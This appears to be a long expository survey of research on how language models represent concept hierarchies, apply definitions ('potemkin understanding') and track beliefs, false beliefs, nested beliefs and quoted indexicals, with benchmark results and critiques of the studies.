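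The dot product of "animal" with "bird − animal" is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, and that of "bird" with "robin − bird" is ¼ − ¼ = 0. Park and colleagues prove that, if such vectors exist, the step from a category to a narrower one is orthogonal to the vector of the broader category. The robin vector is then the animal vector, plus a step that distinguishes birds from other animals, plus a step that distinguishes robins from other birds. Neither step changes the component along the animal vector.

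Real word vectors don't fit this pattern exactly, so Park and colleagues measured how close they come. They estimated a vector in Gemma-2B for each of 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in nested categories. When they estimated a category's vector from 70 percent of its words, the remaining words had dot products with it close to the predicted value, and random words had dot products close to zero. The difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was also nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector. Llama 3 gave largely the same results.

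They also intervened by adding the step from "plant" to "animal". This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the intervention comes after the last layer, so its effect follows from the dot products by arithmetic and adds little to the measurements of the word vectors.

### Whether the geometry reflects meaning

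The toy calculation doesn't depend on robins being like owls. If "blegg" means a robin or a dog, its vector is (½, 0, ½, 0), and it satisfies the same equations as "bird". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection with their own made-up categories in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Their worked example adds the word vectors, but Park's definition requires averaging them, and the parent-child equation fails as a result. The equation holds when the vectors are averaged, so the objection is still valid.

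Golechha and colleagues also ran the same code on real word vectors. They found near-orthogonality for groups of unrelated objects, and for joy and sadness, which they had expected to point in opposite directions. They found it even when they replaced the trained vectors with random ones. Part of the reason is that Park and colleagues first apply whitening, a transformation that pushes word vectors toward right angles. Random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal even without whitening. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the cosine between two of them (their dot product rescaled to run from −1 to 1) is typically about 0.02 from zero.

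Park and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that orthogonality appears automatically when every word used to estimate "bird" is also used to estimate "animal", as in the toy example. To break this overlap, they separately picked 70 percent of the words for each category. The cosine stayed near zero with the original vectors but moved to around −0.2 when they shuffled the vectors among the words. The meanings of the words therefore contribute something, since a vector estimated from some bird words also fits other bird words.

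Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain how language models can represent a hierarchy of concepts without any special machinery for categories. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to occur close together in text. On their fitted curve, each extra step between two words in WordNet weakens this association by about 71 percent. They prove that if the association depends only on WordNet distance and shrinks as that distance grows, the main directions in the word vectors will separate broad categories before narrow ones. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

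They found this order in Gemma-2B and also in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Vectors they built from the fitted curve alone reproduced the near-orthogonality of parent and child. We therefore can't infer from the geometry that a model has a mechanism for handling categories. The model may still use the geometry in later computation, however the geometry arose.

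The word vectors are the same in every context, so they can't record that a particular wug is a robin. As Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Park's method also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, which rules out facts like Babe Ruth being a baseball player. They instead study the intermediate layers, where the activity depends on the surrounding text. Nava and Wyart cite their work as evidence that a simple linear transformation can predict a category's representation from that of something that falls under it.

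### Potemkin understanding

We can often tell whether something falls under a concept by applying a definition. A haiku, for example, has three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can state a definition can also apply it.

Their argument begins with why exams work for people. Nobody could test every use of a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

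Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S also agrees with f* on all of X. A person who marks every string in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept.

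Now let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. It may include an interpretation that agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. A model with that interpretation would pass the test without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and they call each string that the model gets wrong a potemkin. They conclude that a keystone is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. It is enough, though, for F_l to be a subset of F_h, because a model that made only some of the mistakes people make would not make the test invalid.

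To look for potemkins, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts. The concepts came from literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), game theory (such as strict dominance) and psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models also had three tasks that required using the concept:

- In classification, the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. The examples included new poems, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that behavioral scientists had labeled.
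- In generation, it produced an instance that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers on the concepts that a model had defined correctly, rounded to whole numbers. Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification error rates so that guessing scores 1, which makes the overall rate 0.55. The table gives the rates before doubling.

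| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 28 | 40 | 40 |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a line so that it rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". Asked separately, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. In another example, it stated the triangle inequality correctly but failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would work.

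A definition alone may be too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues mention a student who can recite the quadratic formula but might not be able to use it. They therefore simulated harder keystones that also required correct answers to some classification questions, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more such questions correctly. They report that this measure rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra questions, a gain they call modest. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that got 90 percent of questions right, with errors falling at random, would meet it only 35 percent of the time.

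### Incoherence and the lower bound

A model could fail to apply a concept because its idea of the concept is consistent but wrong, or because that idea changes from one question to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether its output was an instance of the concept. They counted conflicting answers as incoherent and again doubled the rate, so that 1 means no better than guessing.

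The average incoherence score was 0.22, which means the answers conflicted about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o had the highest score, at 0.64, and the reasoning model o3-mini the lowest, at 0.03. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence and not just misunderstanding. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 0.04 but got about half of the editing questions wrong. R1 must have failed for some other reason, such as a stable misconception or a weakness in a skill the task requires.

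They also built an automatic procedure that needs no human labels. It starts with a question from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes and answers five related questions, then grades its answers in a new query. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it.

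Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the rate of such disagreements is a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. When a model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either while answering, if the answer was wrong, or while grading, if the answer was right. When it accepts a wrong answer, the error isn't counted, so the true rate can only be higher. The average disagreement rate was 31 percent, or 0.62 on the doubled scale.

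The bound holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and the design makes this doubtful. The procedure also had models write slightly wrong answers on purpose and counted an error when the grader accepted one, so that graders could not do well by approving everything. A grader that approved everything would disagree with the expected result half the time and score 1. Gemini 2.0's score of 0.86 could therefore come mostly from lenient grading. The scores also fit poorly with the incoherence test, where Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were by far the most incoherent models. On the automatic procedure, they had the lowest and third-lowest rates. If both tests measured how stable a model's concepts are, they should rank the models more similarly.

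### Can people who define a concept apply it?

Potemkins count as a distinctively nonhuman failure only if people who can define a concept can also apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this assumption with examples of errors that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. This is convincing for the triangle, where applying the definition takes little more than subtraction and addition, but less so for the rest of the benchmark. Scores from people who had defined the concepts correctly and then done the same tasks would be better evidence.

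A person can define a concept correctly and still misapply it for ordinary reasons. Someone who has learned English only from books could define slant rhyme but misjudge which words rhyme, because the task also requires knowing how they sound. Language models also learn mostly from text, so their failures with rhymes or syllables may reflect limited knowledge of sound more than a poor grasp of the concept. Labeling a Reddit post as an example of the sunk cost fallacy requires judging the writer's reasons, and the researchers relied on experts for the correct answers to this task. Sloman's participants knew that penguins are birds but were less willing to treat them as birds when extending a new property, so people don't always use what they can state, even with familiar categories.

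If the assumption is wrong, the claim that no person could show this combination of right and wrong answers is weaker. But a correct definition from these models was still a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, just as a model's knowing what Mary knew about the moldy chips was a poor guide to whether it could predict what she would do. Role-play raises a similar problem, since a model may be able to state what its character doesn't know and still answer as if the character knew it.

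Mancoridis and colleagues also generalize a long way from definitions to exams when they say that their results invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Many exams consist mainly of problems that require using concepts. Models' failure to apply definitions shows that definitions are bad keystones for them, but not that a set of varied problems would be too. The automatic procedure does start from exam questions, but its results depend on how well the models grade.

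These rates were measured on models from 2024 and early 2025, so they can't be taken as the rates of current models. On this benchmark, reasoning before answering gave no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, made the fewest errors in classification but tied for the most in editing. On CenterBench, however, reasoning mode greatly improved answers about deeply nested clauses. Those sentences contain everything a model needs to work out the answer, while applying a concept such as haiku or a cognitive bias also requires knowledge that its definition doesn't supply.

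## Beliefs inside reports: what someone thinks and what is true

When a text states what someone believes, it contains the answer to a question about that belief, but a model's knowledge of the world can interfere with its response. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they believe people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. The correct answer is 10 percent, even though the belief is false. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, the data scientist James Zou says that ChatGPT instead asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth.

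"Believes" and "knows" both embed a claim in a sentence about a person, but only "knows" implies that the claim is true. Anna can believe that a red cup is blue, but she cannot know it. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive. The implication remains when the verb is negated. "Mary doesn't know that the shop is open" still implies that it is open, while "Mary doesn't believe that the shop is open" does not.

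To keep track of beliefs, a system needs to store claims that may be false separately from the facts. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) shows this with memo, a programming language for modeling what people think. In its example, a box with a candy label contains a pencil, and a friend guesses the contents from the label. The command "thinks" creates a second variable for the contents as the friend imagines them, which can hold "candy" while the original holds "pencil". If the program uses "knows" instead, the friend has access to the original variable, and the program wrongly predicts that the friend will guess "pencil". A language model that treated belief as knowledge would make the same mistake and answer every question about what someone believes with what is true.

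### KaBLE

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a test for this called KaBLE, short for Knowledge and Belief Evaluation. The journal version, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The questions use 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. According to one true statement, people in the United States communicate in more than 350 languages. According to one false statement, Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Several tasks put a statement like these in place of X:

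| Question | Answer if X is true | Answer if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| I believe that X. Is it true that X? | Yes | No |
| I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | Yes | Yes |
| Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X? | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4o confirmed the user's belief 98.2 percent of the time when X was true but 64.4 percent when X was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives averages for models released before GPT-4o and for GPT-4o and later models:

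| Measure (%) | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5 | 91.5 |
| Drop when the user's belief is false | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Drop when a third person's belief is false | 15.5 | 1.6 |

The newer models were much better at spotting false statements and at reporting Mary's false beliefs, but only slightly better at acknowledging the user's. Suzgun and colleagues also conclude that the models lack a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth.

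### Answering a different question

"I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" is an odd thing to ask. People who write something like it usually want to know whether X is true, and companies train chatbots to correct users' mistakes. A model might therefore understand the belief report and still answer whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested this explanation on ten open-weight models. The models received the KaBLE statements phrased with "believe" and with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose" and "vaguely remember". In a sample of their written reasoning, the models checked whether X was true in 43 percent of answers. When X was false, 25.1 percent of the answers with this check were right, compared with 75.8 percent of those without it.

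Some prompts might cause both the checking and the errors, so Nguyen and Salim tested the link by adding an instruction. Without one, accuracy on false claims was 48.3 percent, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. Telling the models to check the facts lowered it to 37.2 percent. Telling them that their job was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts, raised it to 80.7 percent. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for "believe" in six of the models.

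| Model | X true | X false | X false, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

Qwen 3.5 shows this failure even though it came out in 2026, while the largest Llama and Gemma models, which are older, hardly show it. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed frontier models.

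The results for "I seriously doubt that X" are even better evidence for their explanation. The gap reversed, and the models confirmed the user's doubt less often when X was true (54.4 percent) than when X was false (69.1 percent). Trouble with false statements alone would not produce this reversal, but judging whether the user's attitude was correct would, because doubting a true statement is a mistake.

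The instruction's effect is not conclusive, because the correct answer to all these questions is "yes", and an instruction that made models agree more readily would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options and got similar results, which rules out a preference for the letter A but not for the word "yes". Questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", would settle this, but Nguyen and Salim leave them to future work. They also reduced the models' attention to X while they answered, which clearly helped only one of the ten models.

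If fact-checking causes the errors, reasoning mode could make them worse by giving the model more opportunity to check facts. That would explain why DeepSeek R1 scored so low, though nobody has tested R1 with the instruction.

### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

The difference between first-person and third-person reports supports the objection. If models could not represent a false claim as someone's belief, Mary's false beliefs should cause as much trouble as the user's, but in newer models they cause almost none. Few people would ask whether Mary believes X to find out whether X is true, so a question about her gives a model less reason to check X. "Mary believes the shop is open" usually describes only what Mary thinks, while "I believe the shop is open" is usually a cautious way of telling someone that it is open. This is why "the shop is open, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd.

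But the same difference also counts against the models. The question "Do I believe that X?" has a plain literal meaning, and the same rule answers it whoever holds the belief, so a system that applied the rule reliably would do equally well with "I" and "Mary". The older models also lost 15.5 percent on third-person beliefs, which a habit of correcting users doesn't explain well. It is also unclear whether training to correct users causes the fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim tested only fine-tuned models and only first-person statements, and without testing the base versions they couldn't tell whether fine-tuning makes the difference.

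Newer models therefore seem able to distinguish what someone believes from what is true, but many don't do so reliably when the false belief is the user's. This matters in practice whichever explanation is right. For example, if a model assisting a therapist corrects a patient's belief instead of reporting it, the therapist loses information they need.

### False-belief stories

KaBLE states the belief outright, but in a false-belief story the reader has to infer it. For example, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is out, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The question is where David will look for the wine when he comes back, and the correct answer is the garage. Psychologists have used such stories since 1983 to test whether children can attribute to someone a belief that the children themselves know is false. Most children begin to do this at around four. *Traces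 of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a human score of 83 percent on the false-belief questions in one widely used set.

The dispute about language models began in 2023 with a paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, published in a journal the following year. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, which the models could not have memorized. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski argued that the ability had emerged from language modeling. Ullman replied with altered stories, including the one with the transparent bag of popcorn, and concluded from GPT-3.5's failures that the models probably had no such ability. The results are compatible because the comparison with six-year-olds concerns GPT-4, not GPT-3.5.

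Reasoning mode has made models much harder to mislead with such alterations. When de Haan and colleagues tested Claude, it scored 100 percent with reasoning and 70 percent without, excluding the two types of story that almost every model failed. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label rather than his memory of packing the toys. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. They interpret such cases as showing that the model had the ability to answer correctly but didn't reliably find the right steps. But the question "Why?" may have signalled that something was wrong, since Claude's reply began by agreeing that the answer was questionable. The researchers also used only one story for each alteration.

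More reasoning doesn't always help a model track beliefs better. De Haan and colleagues reprint earlier scores for OpenAI's o3-mini on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of false-belief stories that also includes questions about true beliefs.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False beliefs (%) | True beliefs (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
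| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, and its average stayed the same. Always assuming that the character is mistaken would produce a similar pattern. The larger model o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37 to 49 percent, but it remained much less accurate on them than on false beliefs, where it was right at least 96 percent of the time.

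### How the ability develops during training

The same confusion appears in much smaller models, where researchers can watch it develop. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested two families of open-weight models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, using copies saved at successive points in training. They used 192 versions of twelve stories like the one about the wine and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two locations.

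Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters got above chance, and only late in pretraining, after far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Pythia models of similar size, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance, so size alone was not enough. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to report where an object was at the start and end of a story before it did well on false beliefs. This order makes sense, since working out what a character missed requires knowing what happened.

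However, this success depended heavily on the word "thinks". When the story ended with "David thinks the wine is in the", the larger OLMo 2 models tended to favor the garage, which was correct. When it ended with "David goes to get the wine from the", they usually favored the fridge, although David could not have known that the wine was there. "Thinks" also shifted them toward the garage when David had watched Marta move the wine to the fridge. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it did so even when the sentence was about Marta, who had moved the wine and so knew where it was.

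A belief introduced by "thinks" can be true or false. The model seems to have treated the word as a sign that someone is mistaken, perhaps because writers often mention a belief when it is wrong. A model using this shortcut would do well on a test made up only of false-belief stories. Later fine-tuning improved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers about David's false belief when the sentence did not contain "thinks", but the effect of the word remained.

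The model was also inconsistent about the events themselves, and tended to name the character who later moved the object as the one who first put it in place. Yet David believes the wine is in the garage only because he put it there. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to track minds. They tested only models with publicly available copies saved during training, so the findings may not hold for larger models.

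### What newer models still get wrong

Ordinary false-belief stories no longer give the strongest models much trouble. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items from 46 tasks adapted from psychology, including some new ones. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 percent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80 percent. The 22 models averaged between 90 and 100 percent on most questions from the established tests.

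Working out what someone else can perceive is still hard for language models. Their median accuracy on these questions was about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options, which suggests that they made a consistent mistake rather than guessing at random. The altered stories that de Haan's models failed on also depended on what a returning character could see. Tong and colleagues had the models answer with only a letter, so reasoning mode might improve these scores.

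Models also do badly on longer stories in which several people move around and talk. On MuMa-ToM, a test of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6 percent and people 93.5 percent. To find out why, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had the model first translate the story into a list of formal actions, such as "open" and "tell". An ordinary program then worked out the situation after each action, and the model answered the question using the program's record. This raised Claude's score to 88.6 percent and GPT-4o's from 41.8 to 88.8 percent.

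Yi and colleagues conclude that such tests mostly measure how well models follow events, not how well they reason about beliefs. But the program's record also lists who has seen each object and heard each remark, and establishing this is a large part of working out what someone believes. The result shows that models can answer well once they have this information in an organized form. The researchers examined 40 remaining errors by GPT-4o on two of the tests and found that 27 came from faulty reasoning about beliefs or hypotheticals, even though the record was correct.

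In most false-belief stories, what a character believes depends on whether they saw something. In real life, people also have to judge whether what they saw is a good enough reason to change their minds. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this judgment for someone else. In its example, Noor believes a cappuccino contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam is enough to change that belief, but noticing a carton of almond milk nearby is not. Models often treated seeing the carton as enough.

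The best of 18 models, MiniMax-M2.5, was right 86 percent of the time about whether the belief should change, while three graduate students averaged 94 percent. The gap was wider when the task was to choose the character's resulting belief, with 75 percent for the best model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, and 94 percent for the students. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion about evidence, since a carton next to the cup does make almond milk more likely. The annotators agreed well but not perfectly, and the test has no answer for a character who becomes less sure without changing their mind.

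### Beliefs about beliefs

Short stories about what one person thinks another thinks have also become easy for language models. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 answered every classic second-order question correctly. Claude with reasoning also made no mistakes on a set of true-or-false questions with up to five levels of nesting. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give a character a particular belief. Older models succeeded less often when that belief was about another character's belief than when it was first-order, while newer models succeeded equally often at both. In CogToM, scores are still about 15 percent lower for second-order false beliefs than for first-order ones, but that is an average over all 22 models, old and new.

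A question with several levels of belief may require much less reasoning than its wording suggests. Suppose Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in the fridge. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" has two levels, but this one event is enough to answer it. Now suppose Ben leaves, Amy moves the cake to the cupboard, and Ben sees her do it through the window without her noticing. Both know the cake is in the cupboard, but Amy thinks Ben thinks it is in the fridge. Answering the same question now takes two events, because the move determines what Amy thinks and the earlier scene determines what she thinks Ben thinks.

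You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, turn this into a measure. For a chain of k people, they take each shorter chain that starts with the first person (Amy, then Amy and Ben, and so on) and find the latest event that settles it. If s₁ to sₖ are these events, the effective order r of the question is the number of different events among them:

r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

In the first cake story r is 1, and in the second it is 2. Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in an older test, Hi-ToM, had an effective order of four. In 85 percent of the 120, the correct answer also matched the answer for a shorter chain or the object's real location. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow four levels.

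You et al. wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event, and gave them to four recent models. The models answered directly, without a prompt to reason step by step. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
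| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Three of the four models missed over a quarter of the single-level questions, so nesting is not the only difficulty. The stories contain enough deceptions, misunderstandings and delayed messages to support five-level questions, and a model has to sort through all of them even to answer a simple one. When the models got a nested question wrong, they often used the event that determines the answer for a shorter chain, as if the question had one fewer person in it.

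Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-6 Sol only moderately. It scored 42 percent at four levels and 44 percent at five on the half of the questions that used ordinary narratives. It helped much more when You et al. had the model list who witnessed each event and who knew about it, then used a program to look up the answer. GPT-6 Sol's score at five levels rose to 90 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from 14 to 81 percent. These models could usually extract the relevant facts from the story but often failed to combine them.

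People also did badly, answering 33.3 percent of the questions correctly overall and about 9 percent of those with four or five levels. The comparison is unfair to them because they could not reread the stories. Still, it would be odd to conclude from a model's failures at four levels that it has no grasp of belief. The scores at two levels are better evidence, because most adults can follow stories like the second cake story.

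Games can test how models reason about beliefs about beliefs without asking them directly. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The program adapted to what the employee was likely to expect, so a good player had to consider how each choice would change the employer's next move. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less, averaging 18.5 points per round, but rose to the human level, with 27.8 points, when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing.

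The earnings alone don't show that the models predicted well. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average from 14.2 to 22.4 points, although its predictions were worse than chance. Across the groups, players who switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so part of the gain may have come from less predictable play. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the sequence of choices. For people, the best fit was a strategy that takes into account how one's own move affects the opponent's expectations.

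In rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. But the conditions favored GPT-5, because people had three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason first and had the history of earlier rounds in its prompt.

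## Words that are quoted or read aloud and not asserted

A belief report usually puts someone's thoughts in the writer's words, but a quotation reproduces the person's own words, so the reader also has to keep track of who is speaking.

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) contrasts "Jim went to Paris", which uses a name to talk about a man, with "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to talk about the name itself. A reader can't replace a mentioned word even with a synonym, since "bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" does not.

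Writers can report speech indirectly, as in "Anna said that she was tired", or directly, as in "Anna said, 'I am tired.'" Direct quotation keeps Anna's exact words, including the "I", which refers to Anna and not the writer.

### "I" and "tomorrow" inside a quotation

Words like "I", "here" and "tomorrow" are called indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who is speaking, where and when. On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* attributes to the philosopher David Kaplan, "I" always refers to the speaker and "tomorrow" to the day after the one on which they speak. Inside a direct quotation, the relevant speaker and day are those of the original remark. Suppose Ben says one of these sentences on a Friday:

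| Ben's sentence | "I" | "tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday, Anna said that I would leave tomorrow. | Ben | Saturday |
| On Monday, Anna said, "I will leave tomorrow." | Anna | Tuesday |

Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested whether language models recognize that quotation marks can change who "I" refers to. In one item, a student called Stephen introduces a friend, Adam, and ends with either "Adam says that I will get good grades" or a version that puts Adam's remark in quotation marks. The question is who will get good grades, and the answer should be Stephen without the quotation marks and Adam with them.

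The introduction also had two versions. In one, Adam always encourages Stephen, which makes Stephen the more natural answer. In the other, Adam outperforms everyone and brags about it, which makes Adam more natural. The introduction should not affect the answer, so it was misleading in half the items. The test had 100 sentences for each of "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow", each in four versions, for a total of 1,600 questions.

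GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 99 percent on "I" without quotation marks. Most of the drop with quotation marks came from DeepSeek, which got only 17 percent right when the context favored Stephen. GPT-4o and Gemini still averaged over 94 percent, and Claude averaged 89 percent.

The results for "here" were different. One item mentions a conversation in Milwaukee, but the narrator is in Denver. Without quotation marks, all four models based their choice almost entirely on which city the context favored. With quotation marks, accuracy ranged from about 37 percent for GPT-4o to over 97 percent for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the best model on quoted "here" but the worst on quoted "I". A system that had learned one general rule for quotations should do about equally well on both.

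The results for "tomorrow" are harder to interpret. In one item, Donald said last summer that Carl would have a visa appointment "tomorrow", and the question is whether Carl has already had it or will have it in the future. If Donald's words are in quotation marks, the appointment was last summer. Oğuz and colleagues report that Claude and Gemini always chose the answer that is correct only without quotation marks, while GPT-4o chose it 94 percent of the time and DeepSeek 83 percent.

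However, their published sample items swap the two correct answers, marking "will do it in the future" as correct for the quoted sentence. If they scored the whole test with these labels, the models mostly answered that Carl had already had the appointment, which is right for the quoted sentences. The sample items for "you" have the same error, so those scores are uncertain too. Whichever labels they used, the models mostly gave the same answer about "tomorrow" with and without quotation marks.

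Giving the same answer may not be a mistake, because many English speakers don't follow the standard rule for "tomorrow". In *Tomorrow isn’t always a day away*, Anderson (2019) showed 72 people comic strips in which, for example, Kate promises to water Kevin's plants the next day and then doesn't. The caption under the last panel was "Kevin is angry because Kate said that she would water his plants tomorrow", which makes sense only if "tomorrow" means the day after Kate's promise. Participants rated the naturalness of such captions 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.4 for captions with "the next day" and 2.9 for captions that named the wrong day. A small group rated the "tomorrow" captions very low. For many speakers, then, Carl's appointment could be in the past even without quotation marks.

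In some languages, even "I" can refer to someone other than the speaker without quotation marks. In Turkish, some sentences of the form "Burak thinks that I left" can mean that Burak thinks Burak left. Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman (2024) tested models on such sentences in *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me*, and GPT-4o did very badly. The later English study suggests that the models may have been trained on too little Turkish, or that the test was harder because Turkish speakers can leave out the word for "I".

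All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. *VakyArth* (2026) is a newer test that includes words like "here" in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one item, two speakers are at different gates, and models often get wrong which gate each speaker means by "here". But the test does not compare quoted with unquoted words.

### Moore's paradox

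Quotation marks show a reader that the words belong to someone else. Speech usually has no such marks, so listeners have to work out from the situation whether a speaker is vouching for the words. The interpretation depends on this in a kind of sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is."

Both halves of the sentence can be true together, since it often rains without a particular person knowing. Yet it would be absurd to say the sentence sincerely. According to *Some Paradoxes of Counterprivacy*, Moore's solution was that the sentence does not contradict itself, but a speaker who says the first half implies a belief that they then deny.

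The absurdity disappears if the sentence is about someone else ("It is raining, but Anna doesn't believe that it is") or about the past ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it"). It also disappears if the speaker is only supposing that the sentence is true. *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox* (2011) explains that Ludwig Wittgenstein described the paradox in terms of the contrast between asserting and supposing. "I believe it is raining" works much like "it is raining" when someone asserts it, but not when someone supposes it.

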